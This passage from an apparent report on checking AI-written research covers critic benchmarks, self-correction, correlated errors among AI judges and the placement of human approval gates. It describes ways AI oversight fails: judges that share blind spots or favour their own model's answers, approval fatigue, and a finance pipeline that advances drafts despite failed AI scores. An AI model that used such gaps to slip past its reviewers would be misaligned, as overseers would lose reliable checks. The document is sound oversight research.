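A detection rate measured on planted errors may be too high for several reasons. Nguyen and colleagues point to one in their own benchmark, where one language model wrote the errors and another filtered them. The critics are also language models, so they may be good at noticing the kinds of errors that language models write, which could differ from the errors that worry experts most.

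A planted error can also leave clues that a real one does not. If an experimenter changes the 2 percent fall in employment to 5 percent in one sentence of the minimum-wage report, the tables still show 2 percent. A bad choice of neighbouring states affects every number in the report in the same way, so nothing in the text contradicts anything else. The seven omissions in Litvak's test fit this explanation, since deleting a sentence often leaves no contradiction.

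The mix of errors also matters. Litvak spread his errors across the categories on his list, and nobody knows how often each category occurs in real papers. If critics are worst at the most common categories, their rate on real work will be lower than 71 percent.

These tests can also underrate critics, because they count a miss when a critic ignores a harmless planted "error" that a careful human reviewer might also choose to leave out. Two people examined 35 of the 783 SPECS flaws and agreed that 22 were errors a review should mention. They considered nine too minor and disagreed about the other four. Nguyen and colleagues audited 40 of their planted errors and judged 33 to be valid.

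Experimenters can also plant errors that are hard to find. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models insert 713 errors that each broke a central claim of a machine-learning paper, and removed trivial edits. They then asked each critic for a ranked list of suspicious passages. The best critic, GPT-5, listed the right passage in its top ten for 39.1 percent of errors and in its top three for 19.2 percent, so someone with time to check only three passages would have missed about four errors in five.

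Tests on real errors avoid the artificial edits. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 91 errors in 83 papers, all acknowledged by the papers' authors and serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. In May 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 percent of them, and only 6.1 percent of its flags matched a known error. A year later, Jayaram and colleagues used the collection's 29 equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 percent of them, and PAT found 89.7 percent.

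Part of that rise comes from better models, but the two results are not directly comparable. Son and colleagues included duplicated images and inconsistent data, and they graded matches more strictly. PAT's score is also based on 26 catches out of 29, which is compatible with a true rate from about 74 to 96 percent. And a collection of retracted papers contains only errors that somebody has already found, so it can't show how well a critic finds errors that nobody has noticed.

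The difference between a critic's performance on a benchmark and in use can matter more than the choice of critic. Suppose 30 percent of drafts are faulty and the critic wrongly flags 20 percent of the sound ones. If it catches 72 percent of the faulty drafts, the chance that a passed draft is faulty falls to 13 percent. If it catches 72 percent on a benchmark but only 40 percent of the generator's own errors, that chance is 24 percent, while the official will think it is 13. A team can reduce this uncertainty by having experts read a sample of its own generator's drafts in full, including drafts that the critic passed.

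### Flags on sound work

The benchmarks count errors, but the official has to decide about a whole draft, so somebody must define what counts as a flag. Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 published papers, and it reported at least one mistake in 99.2 percent of them. If any reported mistake counts as a flag, almost no paper passes, and readers can infer almost nothing from a flag about whether the paper's conclusions hold, even though most of the reported mistakes were real.

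Counting only serious flags reduces the number of flagged papers. The checker reported potentially substantive mistakes in 24 to 36 percent of papers, depending on where they had appeared. But it then has to judge severity as well as find the mistake. Human annotators considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, and the checker had labelled 24 of those as minor. An official who read only the serious flags would have missed more than a quarter of the substantive mistakes the checker had found.

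A critic that flags nearly everything can't separate faulty work from sound work, and some models come close to doing this. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports a test in which three models read the full text of published articles from eight journals and answered whether each contained "clear errors". Google's Gemma 3 27B flagged almost every article, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B flagged more than 90 percent in six of the journals. The answer depended far more on the model than on the journal. Many of the articles may contain errors, so these figures aren't false-alarm rates.

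The number of comments an AI critic makes can give some indication of a paper's quality. OpenAIReview, using GPT-5.5, made about 22 comments per paper on machine-learning papers that had done badly with reviewers or readers, and about 16 on those that had done well. In pairs with one paper from each group, the one that had done badly drew more comments 83 percent of the time. Comment counts could help an official decide which of several reports to read first. But they don't show which comment matters, and a paper with one fatal flaw may draw very few.

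Running a critic several times finds more errors but gives people more to read. In Son and colleagues' test, o3 found 18 percent of the errors in one run and 38 percent in at least one of four runs. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, each run lists ten possible issues and has a 10 percent chance of including a critical one, so someone has to read about 100 issues from ten runs to find one that is critical.

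Authors can tolerate false objections better than most readers can. Jayaram and colleagues offered an earlier version of PAT to authors at two computer-science conferences. Over 90 percent of survey respondents called its feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56 percent at one conference and 65 percent at the other said it was mostly or entirely factual. An author knows the paper well enough to discard a mistaken objection within minutes. The official with the minimum-wage report did not write it and may need an economist to tell a good objection from a bad one.

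### From finding a fault to fixing it

Many pipelines return the critic's objections to the generator, which then writes a new draft. In the simplest version, *self-correction*, one model reviews and revises its own answer. Early experiments with self-correction went badly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 to solve school mathematics problems, look for mistakes in its answers and try again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two.

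Huang and colleagues found that some of the gains earlier researchers had reported depended on an answer key. Those researchers had used the key to stop the process as soon as the model's answer was right, so a correct answer could never change into a wrong one. GPT-4 rose to 97.5 percent with the key. Without it, the model had to judge which answers to keep, and it couldn't do so reliably. Letting copies of a model criticise one another did not remove the problem. Three copies of an older model reached 83.0 percent after two rounds of debate, which took nine responses, while a simple majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2 percent.

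Later results are more favourable. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in the models' own step-by-step reasoning and found that a range of open models often noticed and corrected them. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found gains from self-correction both with and without outside sources, though the gains were more consistent when the models used them.

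In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models and found that a second attempt without outside help improved average results on every benchmark. The gains were largest on logic puzzles that require assigning true or false to each variable so that a formula comes out true. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check by putting the values in. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rose from 76 to 94 percent on them and changed no correct answers to wrong ones. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75 percent of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong. Across the subtasks of that benchmark, gains were larger where answers were easier to verify.

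That pattern is discouraging for work such as the minimum-wage report, where answers are hard to verify. Better generators may not make self-correction easier either. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting, locating and correcting an error, and finds that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It suggests this is because a stronger model makes fewer errors, but those that remain are deeper and harder to repair. If that is right, a critic's detection rate should also fall when the team switches to a better generator, so the team would have to measure it again.

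A critic can correctly identify a mistake and still fail to fix it. Bianchi and colleagues' checker proposed a correct fix for 75.8 percent of the mistakes it identified. Revision can also make correct answers wrong, and this may not be visible in the overall score. On a set of expert-level questions in Stav and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 34.2 to 35.4 percent, because it changed 10.6 percent of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3 percent from right to wrong. A pipeline that revises after criticism should therefore keep the earlier draft and show the official what changed.

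## When generator and critic miss the same errors

If the first critic passes the minimum-wage report, the official can ask a second one to read it. The earlier comparison between software tests and a second critic was based on the assumption that two critics err independently. In that case, if each misses 40 percent of faulty drafts, both miss only 16 percent.

### What independence requires

Two critics err independently if the second misses the same share of faulty drafts whether or not the first caught the fault. If each critic misses 40 percent of faulty drafts and they always miss the same ones, adding the second critic still leaves 40 percent undetected.

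A generator and a critic that run on the same model aren't guaranteed to be independent, even if they are separate agents with different instructions. Giving the critic a fresh context (the text a model receives before it answers) keeps it from seeing the generator's reasoning, but both agents still have the same training. If that training favours neighbouring states as a comparison group, the generator is likely to choose them and the critic is likely to approve the choice.

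*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes checks by the model that did the work, by a related model in the same family, and by a model from another family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) uses questions about medical images to test whether models have particular trouble checking their own answers. Each judge model assessed wrong answers from six generators in a fresh context, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was overall and how easily each generator's errors were accepted, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were consistently higher when the judge's own model had written it.

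The pattern is less clear in open-ended mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was also worst at spotting errors in Gemini's solutions rather than its own. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors most easily in the solutions by Claude, the weakest of the three. How hard an error is to spot can therefore matter more than whether the critic's own model made it.

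A critic can also find errors that its own model made. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), it can do this by comparing several attempts and investigating where they disagree, concentrating on one claim, looking up a source that the generator never opened, or following checks that people wrote after earlier failures. A critic told to plot restaurant growth before the wage rise could expose the poor comparison, even if its model would have picked the same states.

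### A floor under the miss rate

*Autonomous Research Pipelines* (2026), an anonymous paper about 12 AI agents that write finance papers, gives a formula for critics that share a blind spot. The *shared blind spot*, ρ, is the fraction of a generator's errors that every critic of the same kind misses. Each critic independently catches each remaining error with probability d.

An error can escape n critics in two ways. With probability ρ it lies in the blind spot, where the number of critics makes no difference. With probability 1 − ρ it lies outside, and then all n critics miss it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. Together:

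chance that an error escapes n critics = ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − d)ⁿ

Suppose all critics miss the same 10 percent of errors (ρ = 0.10), and each independently catches 70 percent of the rest (d = 0.70). One critic then misses 37 percent of errors, three together miss 12 percent, and ten still miss 10 percent. Without the shared blind spot, three critics would miss 2.7 percent and ten would miss almost none.

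In this formula, d must be the critic's detection rate for errors outside the blind spot. The paper calls this the "marginal" rate, which normally means the rate over all errors, but the proof uses the narrower meaning. Suppose a team measures that a critic catches 70 percent of all errors, and 10 percent of errors fall in the blind spot, where the critic catches none. Then d is 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. Entering 0.70 instead would predict that one critic misses 37 percent of errors, although the team measured 30 percent.

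Adding critics also increases the number of sound drafts flagged. The table below assumes 100 drafts, 30 of them faulty, with ρ = 0.10, d = 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. It also assumes that a draft passes only if no critic flags it and that the critics' false alarms are independent.

| Critics | Faulty drafts that pass | Sound drafts that pass | Share of passed drafts that are faulty |
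|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 1 | 11.1 | 56.0 | 17% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 35.8 | 9% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 29% |

With ten critics, a draft that passes is almost as likely to be faulty as one that nobody checked, because the three drafts in the blind spot always pass while each new critic wrongly rejects more of the sound ones. Critics that run on the same model would probably repeat some of each other's false alarms, so the effect should be smaller in practice.

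Real errors vary in how hard they are for a critic to catch, rather than dividing neatly into those it never catches and those it catches at a fixed rate. Suppose a critic catches half of all errors 95 percent of the time and the other half 45 percent of the time. It catches 70 percent on average and has some chance of catching any error. Three such critics would still miss 8.3 percent of errors, about three times the rate expected if their misses were independent, because the errors that get past one critic are mostly the hard ones. Ten would miss only about 0.1 percent. Repeating the check therefore keeps helping unless there are errors the critic never catches.

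### A stronger critic or a more independent one

Suppose critic A shares a blind spot with the generator, while critic B is weaker but has no such blind spot. A catches a share d_A of the errors outside its blind spot and none inside it, so it catches d_A(1 − ρ_A) of the total. B is the better single critic when

d_B > d_A(1 − ρ_A)

*Autonomous Research Pipelines* uses catch rates of 0.85 for a larger model and 0.56 for a smaller one. At those rates, B, the smaller model, catches more of the generator's errors only if ρ_A exceeds 0.34, and the paper concludes that capability matters more than independence for the average error. But both models belong to OpenAI's gpt-oss family, so the smaller one is a poor example of an independent critic. The rates also come from planted errors, not from a generator's own mistakes. A team that has measured both critics on its own generator's errors can choose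 the one that caught more without knowing ρ.

The blind spot matters more when the team adds a second critic. With the paper's two rates and a ρ_A of 0.10, one strong critic misses 23.5 percent of errors and one weak critic misses 44 percent. Two strong critics miss 12.0 percent. Two weak critics miss 19.4 percent if they err independently of each other. A strong critic paired with a weak one misses 10.3 percent, about the same as three strong critics.

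That advantage depends on the weak critic catching errors in the strong one's blind spot. If it misses all of those errors too, but still catches 56 percent overall, the mixed pair misses about 15 percent. The team would then do better with a second strong critic.

### The finance error that 30 reviews missed

*Autonomous Research Pipelines* also reports an experiment with 21 errors planted in mathematical derivations. The two gpt-oss models reviewed each one five times at each of three levels of background information, and had to answer in a structured format. The models missed one error in all 30 of its reviews. It concerned the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of how risk affects asset prices, and confused market-wide equilibrium prices with one investor's choice of portfolio.

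In a follow-up with a different prompt, 24 of 25 reviews found the error. The paper describes these as reviews by five model families and treats the contrast with the earlier reviews as evidence that switching families removes the blind spot. However, two of the five "families" were the same gpt-oss models that had failed before. The larger one also found the error in three of five reviews when it was given only the derivation and asked to check it for errors.

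| Model | Structured format | Follow-up prompt | Free form |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 of 15 | 4 of 5 | not reported |
| Llama, Gemma and Mistral models | not reported | 15 of 15 | not reported |

The gpt-oss models could find the error, so the structured format probably explains most of the failure. The experiment can't show whether the other models would have done better in that format, because the comparison across model families changed both the prompt and the models. A blind spot found with only one format may therefore be partly caused by the instructions, which are easier to change than the model.

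The larger model caught about the same share of all planted errors in both formats, 86 percent in free-form review and 85 percent in structured review. Free-form review raised detection of conceptual errors from 74 to 94 percent but lowered detection of simple algebraic errors from 100 to 86 percent. The paper recommends running both formats, at about twice the cost of one review.

The paper was written partly with the pipeline it studies. According to the paper, AI developed the propositions and proofs and extracted the data, while a person chose the structure and approved each section. Anyone can check the algebra. The data come from a small experiment in one field, so they are illustrative and can't establish how large ρ usually is.

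### How often different models make the same mistakes

Designers often use models from several companies in the hope that they will fail differently. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Isotopes AI whose writers and critics run on different providers' models for this reason. Larger studies suggest that models from different providers often share more errors than designers expect.

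*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second. Choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since good exam writers include a tempting wrong answer.

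These shared errors also affect models that judge other models, because a judge that compares an output with its own answer accepts every wrong answer the two models share. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company.

Raw agreement can exaggerate similarity, because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond chance. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers correct 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model's answers correct 67 percent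 of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51 percent to 41. The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always err together. At an error rate of 8 percent, this correlation implies that when one judge is wrong, a second judge is also wrong about 60 percent of the time.

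If r is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, then

effective number of independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones in how much averaging their judgments reduces random variation. Adding more judges with the same correlation, r, could never raise that number above 1/r, or 1.8. The number doesn't predict how accurate the judges' majority vote will be.

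Choosing judges from different providers did little to reduce shared errors. Errors of strong models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between strong models and small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent. The small models add information that the strong ones lack, but a vote that counts every judge equally can fail to use it.

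Mistakes in the reference answers could also explain some of the correlation. If the answer key is wrong on 3 percent of items and all three judges are right, each of those items counts as a shared error. For judges that appear to be wrong only 8 percent of the time, those items would be a large part of their apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that changing reference answers at random hardly affected the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few wrong reference answers would matter much less.

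Other panels give a rough estimate of the blind spots that models from different companies share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate logically. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average judge was wrong on 32 percent of items, so those 51 make up about 16 percent of its errors. Some of the 51 may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer even when they disagreed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, for 1.6 percent of the questions, none of them gave the right answer. Those questions make up about 17 percent of the best model's errors.

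A panel can still be worth using. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations to check product labels. Together, the judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so changing families helped more here than in the study by Hossain and colleagues. A team can't assume that either result applies to its own work.

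These studies all use questions with reference answers. Models that look for faults in a long document may be less likely to miss the same ones. In Litvak's test, the critics together caught 93 of 100 planted errors, while the best single critic caught 71.

### Debate and voting

In *multi-agent debate*, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A majority vote usually settles the final answer. To show that the exchange helps, an experiment has to compare debate with a vote among agents that never communicate, not just with a single agent.

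*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with simple voting among five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. A single Llama 3.1 8B averaged 62.0 percent, the best form of debate 69.9 and a simple vote 72.4. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 72.1, 73.8 and 76.9. Most of Qwen's gap between voting and debate came from arithmetic, where voting reached 99 percent. On the other six benchmarks, voting and the best form of debate both averaged about 73 percent. Huang and colleagues had also found that voting beat debate on school mathematics.

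Choi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why debate may not help. In their model, each agent holds a degree of belief in every possible answer and strengthens its belief in the answers that other agents give. This works like an urn with six white balls for the right answer and four black ones for the wrong one. If someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, the expected share of white balls stays at 60 percent. Similarly, a debate in the model can raise or lower the agents' belief in the right answer, but the expected change is zero.

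The proof assumes that agents don't give more weight to an answer because it is right. That is unrealistic if one agent produces something that the others can check, such as a counterexample. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents this theory alongside a rival one, in which a response that strongly supports the truth makes the next round more accurate on average. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), the gain from debate depends on whether the first proposals include a right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that giving confident agents more influence moves a debate towards the truth if their confidence tends to track correctness.

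In most experiments with equal budgets, debate has little or no advantage over voting. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models, with three agents debating for three rounds. Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 percentage points on three of the benchmarks, but it never beat a vote among nine separate answers from one model. Nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) also found repeated sampling better under a fixed budget. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate slightly ahead on average, with many wins and losses that largely cancel out. *PACE* (2026) re-examined three earlier studies and found debate ahead of repeated sampling in only 17 to 21 percent of comparisons.

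Voting is less suitable for the minimum-wage report. Five agents can vote on whether employment fell, but shared errors can make them unanimous and wrong. In Kohli's test, unanimous panels were right only 90.9 percent of the time. Voting on objections could do more harm. If one critic objects to the comparison states and four pass the draft, a majority rule would discard the objection even if it is right. Showing the official every objection is safer, although reading them all takes longer. Zhu and colleagues' pipeline similarly passes on its sceptic's objections.

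### Three ways to check one piece of economic theory

*Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) compared three ways of checking AI-written economic theory. All three used Claude Opus 4.8 to study how to design payments that deter students and teachers from manipulating grades. In the first and simplest, Claude wrote a proof in a single pass under strict instructions to justify every step. In the second, Claude proposed results and OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them. A person sorted the objections, and simulations tested some of the claims. The third used separate agents for literature, proofs and code, and a reviewer had to approve each result.

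The Claude–Codex pair caught three of its own false claims, including one that the payments would balance. The reviewer in the multi-agent project rejected a scheme for rewarding honest grading because a teacher's reward did not depend on what that teacher knew. The single pass produced the most polished document but had no outside check. None of the methods produced the exact type of mechanism Koren asked for, and such a mechanism may not exist.

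The comparison doesn't show that using two companies' models made the difference. The two-model setup also included a human and simulations, and the multi-agent project, which used Claude throughout, caught its own faulty scheme. Koren writes that a single confident pass would have let through the false claim about balanced payments, but the single pass in this experiment correctly avoided that claim.

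Two of the runs arrived at the same unusual formula without seeing each other's work, which Koren treats as a reason for more confidence in the formula. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two economists with different training, because Claude proposed the mathematics in both runs and could have made the same mistake twice. Koren also warns that nobody has verified the mathematics and that the evidence comes from one example and one operator. Refuters and reviewers caught false claims in the experiment, but their detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many false claims remain in the three documents.

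## What a gate decides and where it is placed

A gate gives someone the power to hold back the minimum-wage report. Without that power, critics' objections change nothing, however many critics read the report. Designers have to decide who has this power and at which points in the work a person's limited attention is most useful.

### The authority to stop work

A checkpoint is a gate only if work waits there and whoever decides can refuse to let it continue. If the agent can't estimate anything until the official approves the comparison states, that approval is a gate.

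Unlike a gate, advice cannot stop an output. The AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference listed possible errors for committee members, but even a damning AI review could not stop a paper by itself.

The same review can be a gate or monitoring, depending on whether the action it is meant to control has already happened. Monitoring comes too late to stop that action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a checkpoint after a payment, a sent message or a changed record "records consent too late". *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common pattern in which an agent acts and a person inspects the result before the agent commits it or continues. If the official reads the report after the agent has run its calculations but before anyone publishes it, the official can still stop publication. If the agent has already emailed the report to the legislature, the official can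 only send a correction.

A required signature isn't a gate either if the signer can't refuse. If the office must publish on Friday and the form has only a box for approval, the official signs a report that would have gone out anyway. Automated pipelines can have the same defect. *Autonomous Research Pipelines* describes a finance pipeline in which a theory is supposed to score 75 out of 100 from an AI scorer before it advances. The best scores in its two runs were 63 and 69, yet both runs went on to write complete papers. The pipeline also advances its best idea automatically after three rounds of inconclusive review. Such limits keep a pipeline from running forever, but they make the gate only advisory for any draft that fails often enough.

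*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many prompts click approve by reflex. It proposes blocking dangerous actions outright, allowing low-risk ones automatically, and asking a person only about the rest. This reduces the number of prompts, but if the software classes a dangerous action as low-risk, the action runs without human approval.

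Designers can also let a critic agent send outputs back while leaving their release to a person. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends adjustments to the machining of titanium rotor blades. A critic agent checks whether each recommendation is physically plausible, within safety limits and traceable to its sources. The critic can return a recommendation for more work or call a person, but a person must review every recommendation it accepts before anyone uses it in production.

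### The stages of pAI-Econ-claude

Zhu and colleagues designed pAI-Econ-claude for economists who want a theoretical model to explain something they have observed. It has eleven numbered stages and three inserted ones. An AI gate, a scheduled human checkpoint or both can follow a stage.

| Stage | Work | AI gate | Human checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take in the request | | |
| 1 | Refine the puzzle | | 1 |
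| 2 | Place it in the literature | Novelty risk | 2 |
| 2a | Check the real-world facts | Reality fit | |
| 3 | Propose an economic mechanism | | 3 |
| 3b | Match it to a standard model | Canonical fit, theory lineage | |
| 4 | Define the model's basic elements | Model coherence | 4 (hard stop) |
| 5 | Audit the assumptions | | |
| 6 | State propositions | Non-triviality | 5 |
| 7 | Sketch proofs | Proof integrity | |
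| 7b | Run numerical analysis (optional) | | Three more |
| 8 | Search for counterexamples | | 6 |
| 9 | Interpret the results | Economic meaning | |
| 10 | Draft the manuscript | Final mathematics review | |

The agents communicate only through files in a shared workspace. At each stage, an agent reads the files from earlier stages and adds a named file of its own. The gate agents read the same files to reach their verdicts. Computer scientists call this arrangement a *blackboard*. The researcher can intervene by editing a file between two stages, and the next agent will work from the edited version.

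The files matter because some errors don't show in a finished manuscript, such as a model from the wrong family or a proof's unstated assumption that a quantity is positive. A reader can spot these more easily while the rejected alternatives are still visible. In one run, on a market for carbonated drinks, the pipeline considered a standard model in which consumers differ in their preferred location or variety. It rejected that model on the grounds that the difference between urban and rural prices came from how strongly buyers respond to price. An economist can challenge that reason in the files, but the final paper might never mention the rejected model.

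The two gates after stage 3b use a library of standard models. One checks whether the proposed model belongs to its claimed family. The other requires a statement of what the model inherits from its ancestor, what it changes and what it adds. The pipeline must also show that the new result doesn't already follow from the unmodified ancestor.

The agents have little freedom over the order of work. A stage agent chooses how to do its task but not whether to do it. Zhu and colleagues argue that letting agents divide up the work themselves would add ways to fail without adding any signal for detecting the failures.

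### Why the researcher must fix the equilibrium concept

Checkpoint 4 is the only hard stop that depends on a substantive modelling choice. The researcher has to choose the *equilibrium concept*, the rule that determines which combination of people's choices a model predicts. In a Nash equilibrium, for example, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The pipeline's other options cover people who move in sequence, people who lack information about each other, and a planner who chooses for everyone.

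The earlier example of a dominant employer shows how much this choice affects the result. A wage of L dollars attracts L workers, and the last of them adds 24 − L dollars of revenue. In a competitive equilibrium, employers treat the wage as given and hire until the revenue from the last worker equals that wage. This gives L = 24 − L, or 12 workers at $12. If a single employer sets the wage and workers respond, economists would usually use a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which everyone chooses their best option at each step. The employer then hires 8 workers at $8, as before.

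Suppose the government sets a minimum wage of $14. In both versions, employers hire until the last worker adds $14, which gives 10 workers. The algebra is correct in both, but the minimum wage cuts employment from 12 to 10 in the competitive version and raises it from 8 to 10 in the other.

If the researcher changes the equilibrium concept after stage 8, the propositions, the proofs and the search for counterexamples may all have to be redone. Correcting an overstated interpretation at stage 9 usually means rewriting only a paragraph. This is why Zhu and colleagues schedule a human checkpoint for the concept but not for the interpretation.

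### What happens after a verdict

A REFRAME verdict from an AI gate pauses the run. The researcher can confirm the recommended loopback, override the verdict and record the reason, edit the output directly, or end the run. In one test, the prompt wrongly described the American candy market as a monopoly. The reality check returned REFRAME, the researcher confirmed the change, and the pipeline built a model of two competing firms instead. Because this happened at stage 2a, there were no propositions or proofs to redo.

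The AI gates can therefore stop work, but only the researcher can send it back. After a PASS, the run continues without a human decision unless a scheduled checkpoint comes next. No checkpoint follows the gates on economic meaning and the final mathematics, so a false welfare claim that both gates miss will reach the finished manuscript, where the researcher has to find it by reading.

The written reason for an override lets a co-author or referee see which warning the researcher dismissed and judge whether the reason was good enough, but it does not make the override right.

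### Why the council leaves disagreement open

The council at stage 3 consists of the three agents that make proposals and the sceptic that attacks those proposals. At checkpoint 3, the researcher receives a synthesis with the sceptic's objections attached. The agents don't vote or negotiate a joint answer, because a majority of fallible agents can't certify one.

Suppose the agents propose that fast-food chains have the power to set wages, and the sceptic replies that restaurants compete hard for the same workers. Whether a minimum wage can raise employment in the model depends on which position the researcher adopts. If the two were merged into an answer such as "some wage-setting power", the researcher might not notice that there was a choice to make. A researcher who sees both positions can look up how often workers move between chains.

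Leaving the dispute open takes the researcher's time, and it helps only if the researcher can judge the objection. The important disagreement may also never appear, because the four agents, including the sceptic, may run on the same model and all overlook the same alternative.

### Four ways to place a person

Designers can place human reviewers where mistakes are hard to reverse, order checks by how much they detect relative to the resources they use, bring in a person when AI revisions stop improving the output, or bring in a person only when the AI's confidence is low. For the minimum-wage report, these rules would bring in the official at different times.

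| Rule | When the official decides | What the rule takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of late reversal | Before any estimate, to approve the comparison states | Designers know which choices later work depends on |
| Detection per unit of cost | After the software tests and the AI critic | Checks err independently, and someone has measured their detection rates |
| Value of another revision | When new drafts stop improving enough | Someone can measure the improvement |
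| AI uncertainty | Only if the agent's confidence is low | Low confidence goes with a high chance of error |

### Where a late reversal costs most

Zhu and colleagues use the first rule because checkpoints take up the researcher's attention and so can't come after every stage. Other designs use more checkpoints. In *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026), an engineer can approve, change or end the work at every boundary between stages. *NORA* (2026) describes a research agent for spatial data with nine checkpoints. Some depend on events. For example, an attempt to replace missing data with synthetic data needs explicit approval.

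"Irreversible" can mean different things in these designs. An agent may be unable to undo an email or a payment, so a gate prevents harm that might be permanent. A researcher can always change an equilibrium concept but must then redo later work. A gate there prevents wasted work, and it also stops an error from getting through if nobody would have noticed it later.

The value of a gate depends partly on how much work a fault takes to undo and partly on how often the fault occurs. Suppose that each of ten stages takes one unit of work, and that any fault a person doesn't catch immediately comes to light after stage 10. A wrong choice at stage 4 means redoing seven stages instead of one, while a wrong interpretation at stage 9 means redoing two. If the two faults are equally common, a person should check stage 4. But if the choice is wrong 5 percent of the time and the interpretation 40 percent,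 a person who catches every fault saves more work at stage 9, an average of 0.4 units (0.40 × 1) compared with 0.3 at stage 4 (0.05 × 6).

The person must also be able to recognise the fault at that point, and some mistakes are easiest to fix before anyone has the evidence to see them. In Zhu and colleagues' test on drug procurement, the researcher approved the early checkpoints without correcting anything substantive, and the main change came only after the AI's proof check and counterexample search.

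Apart from reducing rework, an early gate can require a researcher to judge a method before seeing the final results. HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research) is a pipeline for studies that use data. In its first version, which Zhu and Wang described in *HLER* in March 2026, a person chose the research question and decided whether to publish. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) added a gate for the identification strategy, the argument for why a comparison shows cause and effect. The researcher must approve the strategy before seeing the final estimates.

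This keeps the result from influencing the choice of method. An official who opposes another wage rise might accept weak comparison states if the estimate is a 2 percent loss of jobs, and demand better ones if it is no loss. Under HLER's order of work, the official could see how restaurants grew before the wage rise, which is relevant to the choice, but not what happened afterwards. If the only gate were at publication, the official could judge the method by its result.

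### Detection per unit of cost

The second rule applies when a draft must pass several gates. *Autonomous Research Pipelines* proves that, for faulty drafts, checking costs least when the gates run in decreasing order of d/c, each gate's detection rate divided by its cost.

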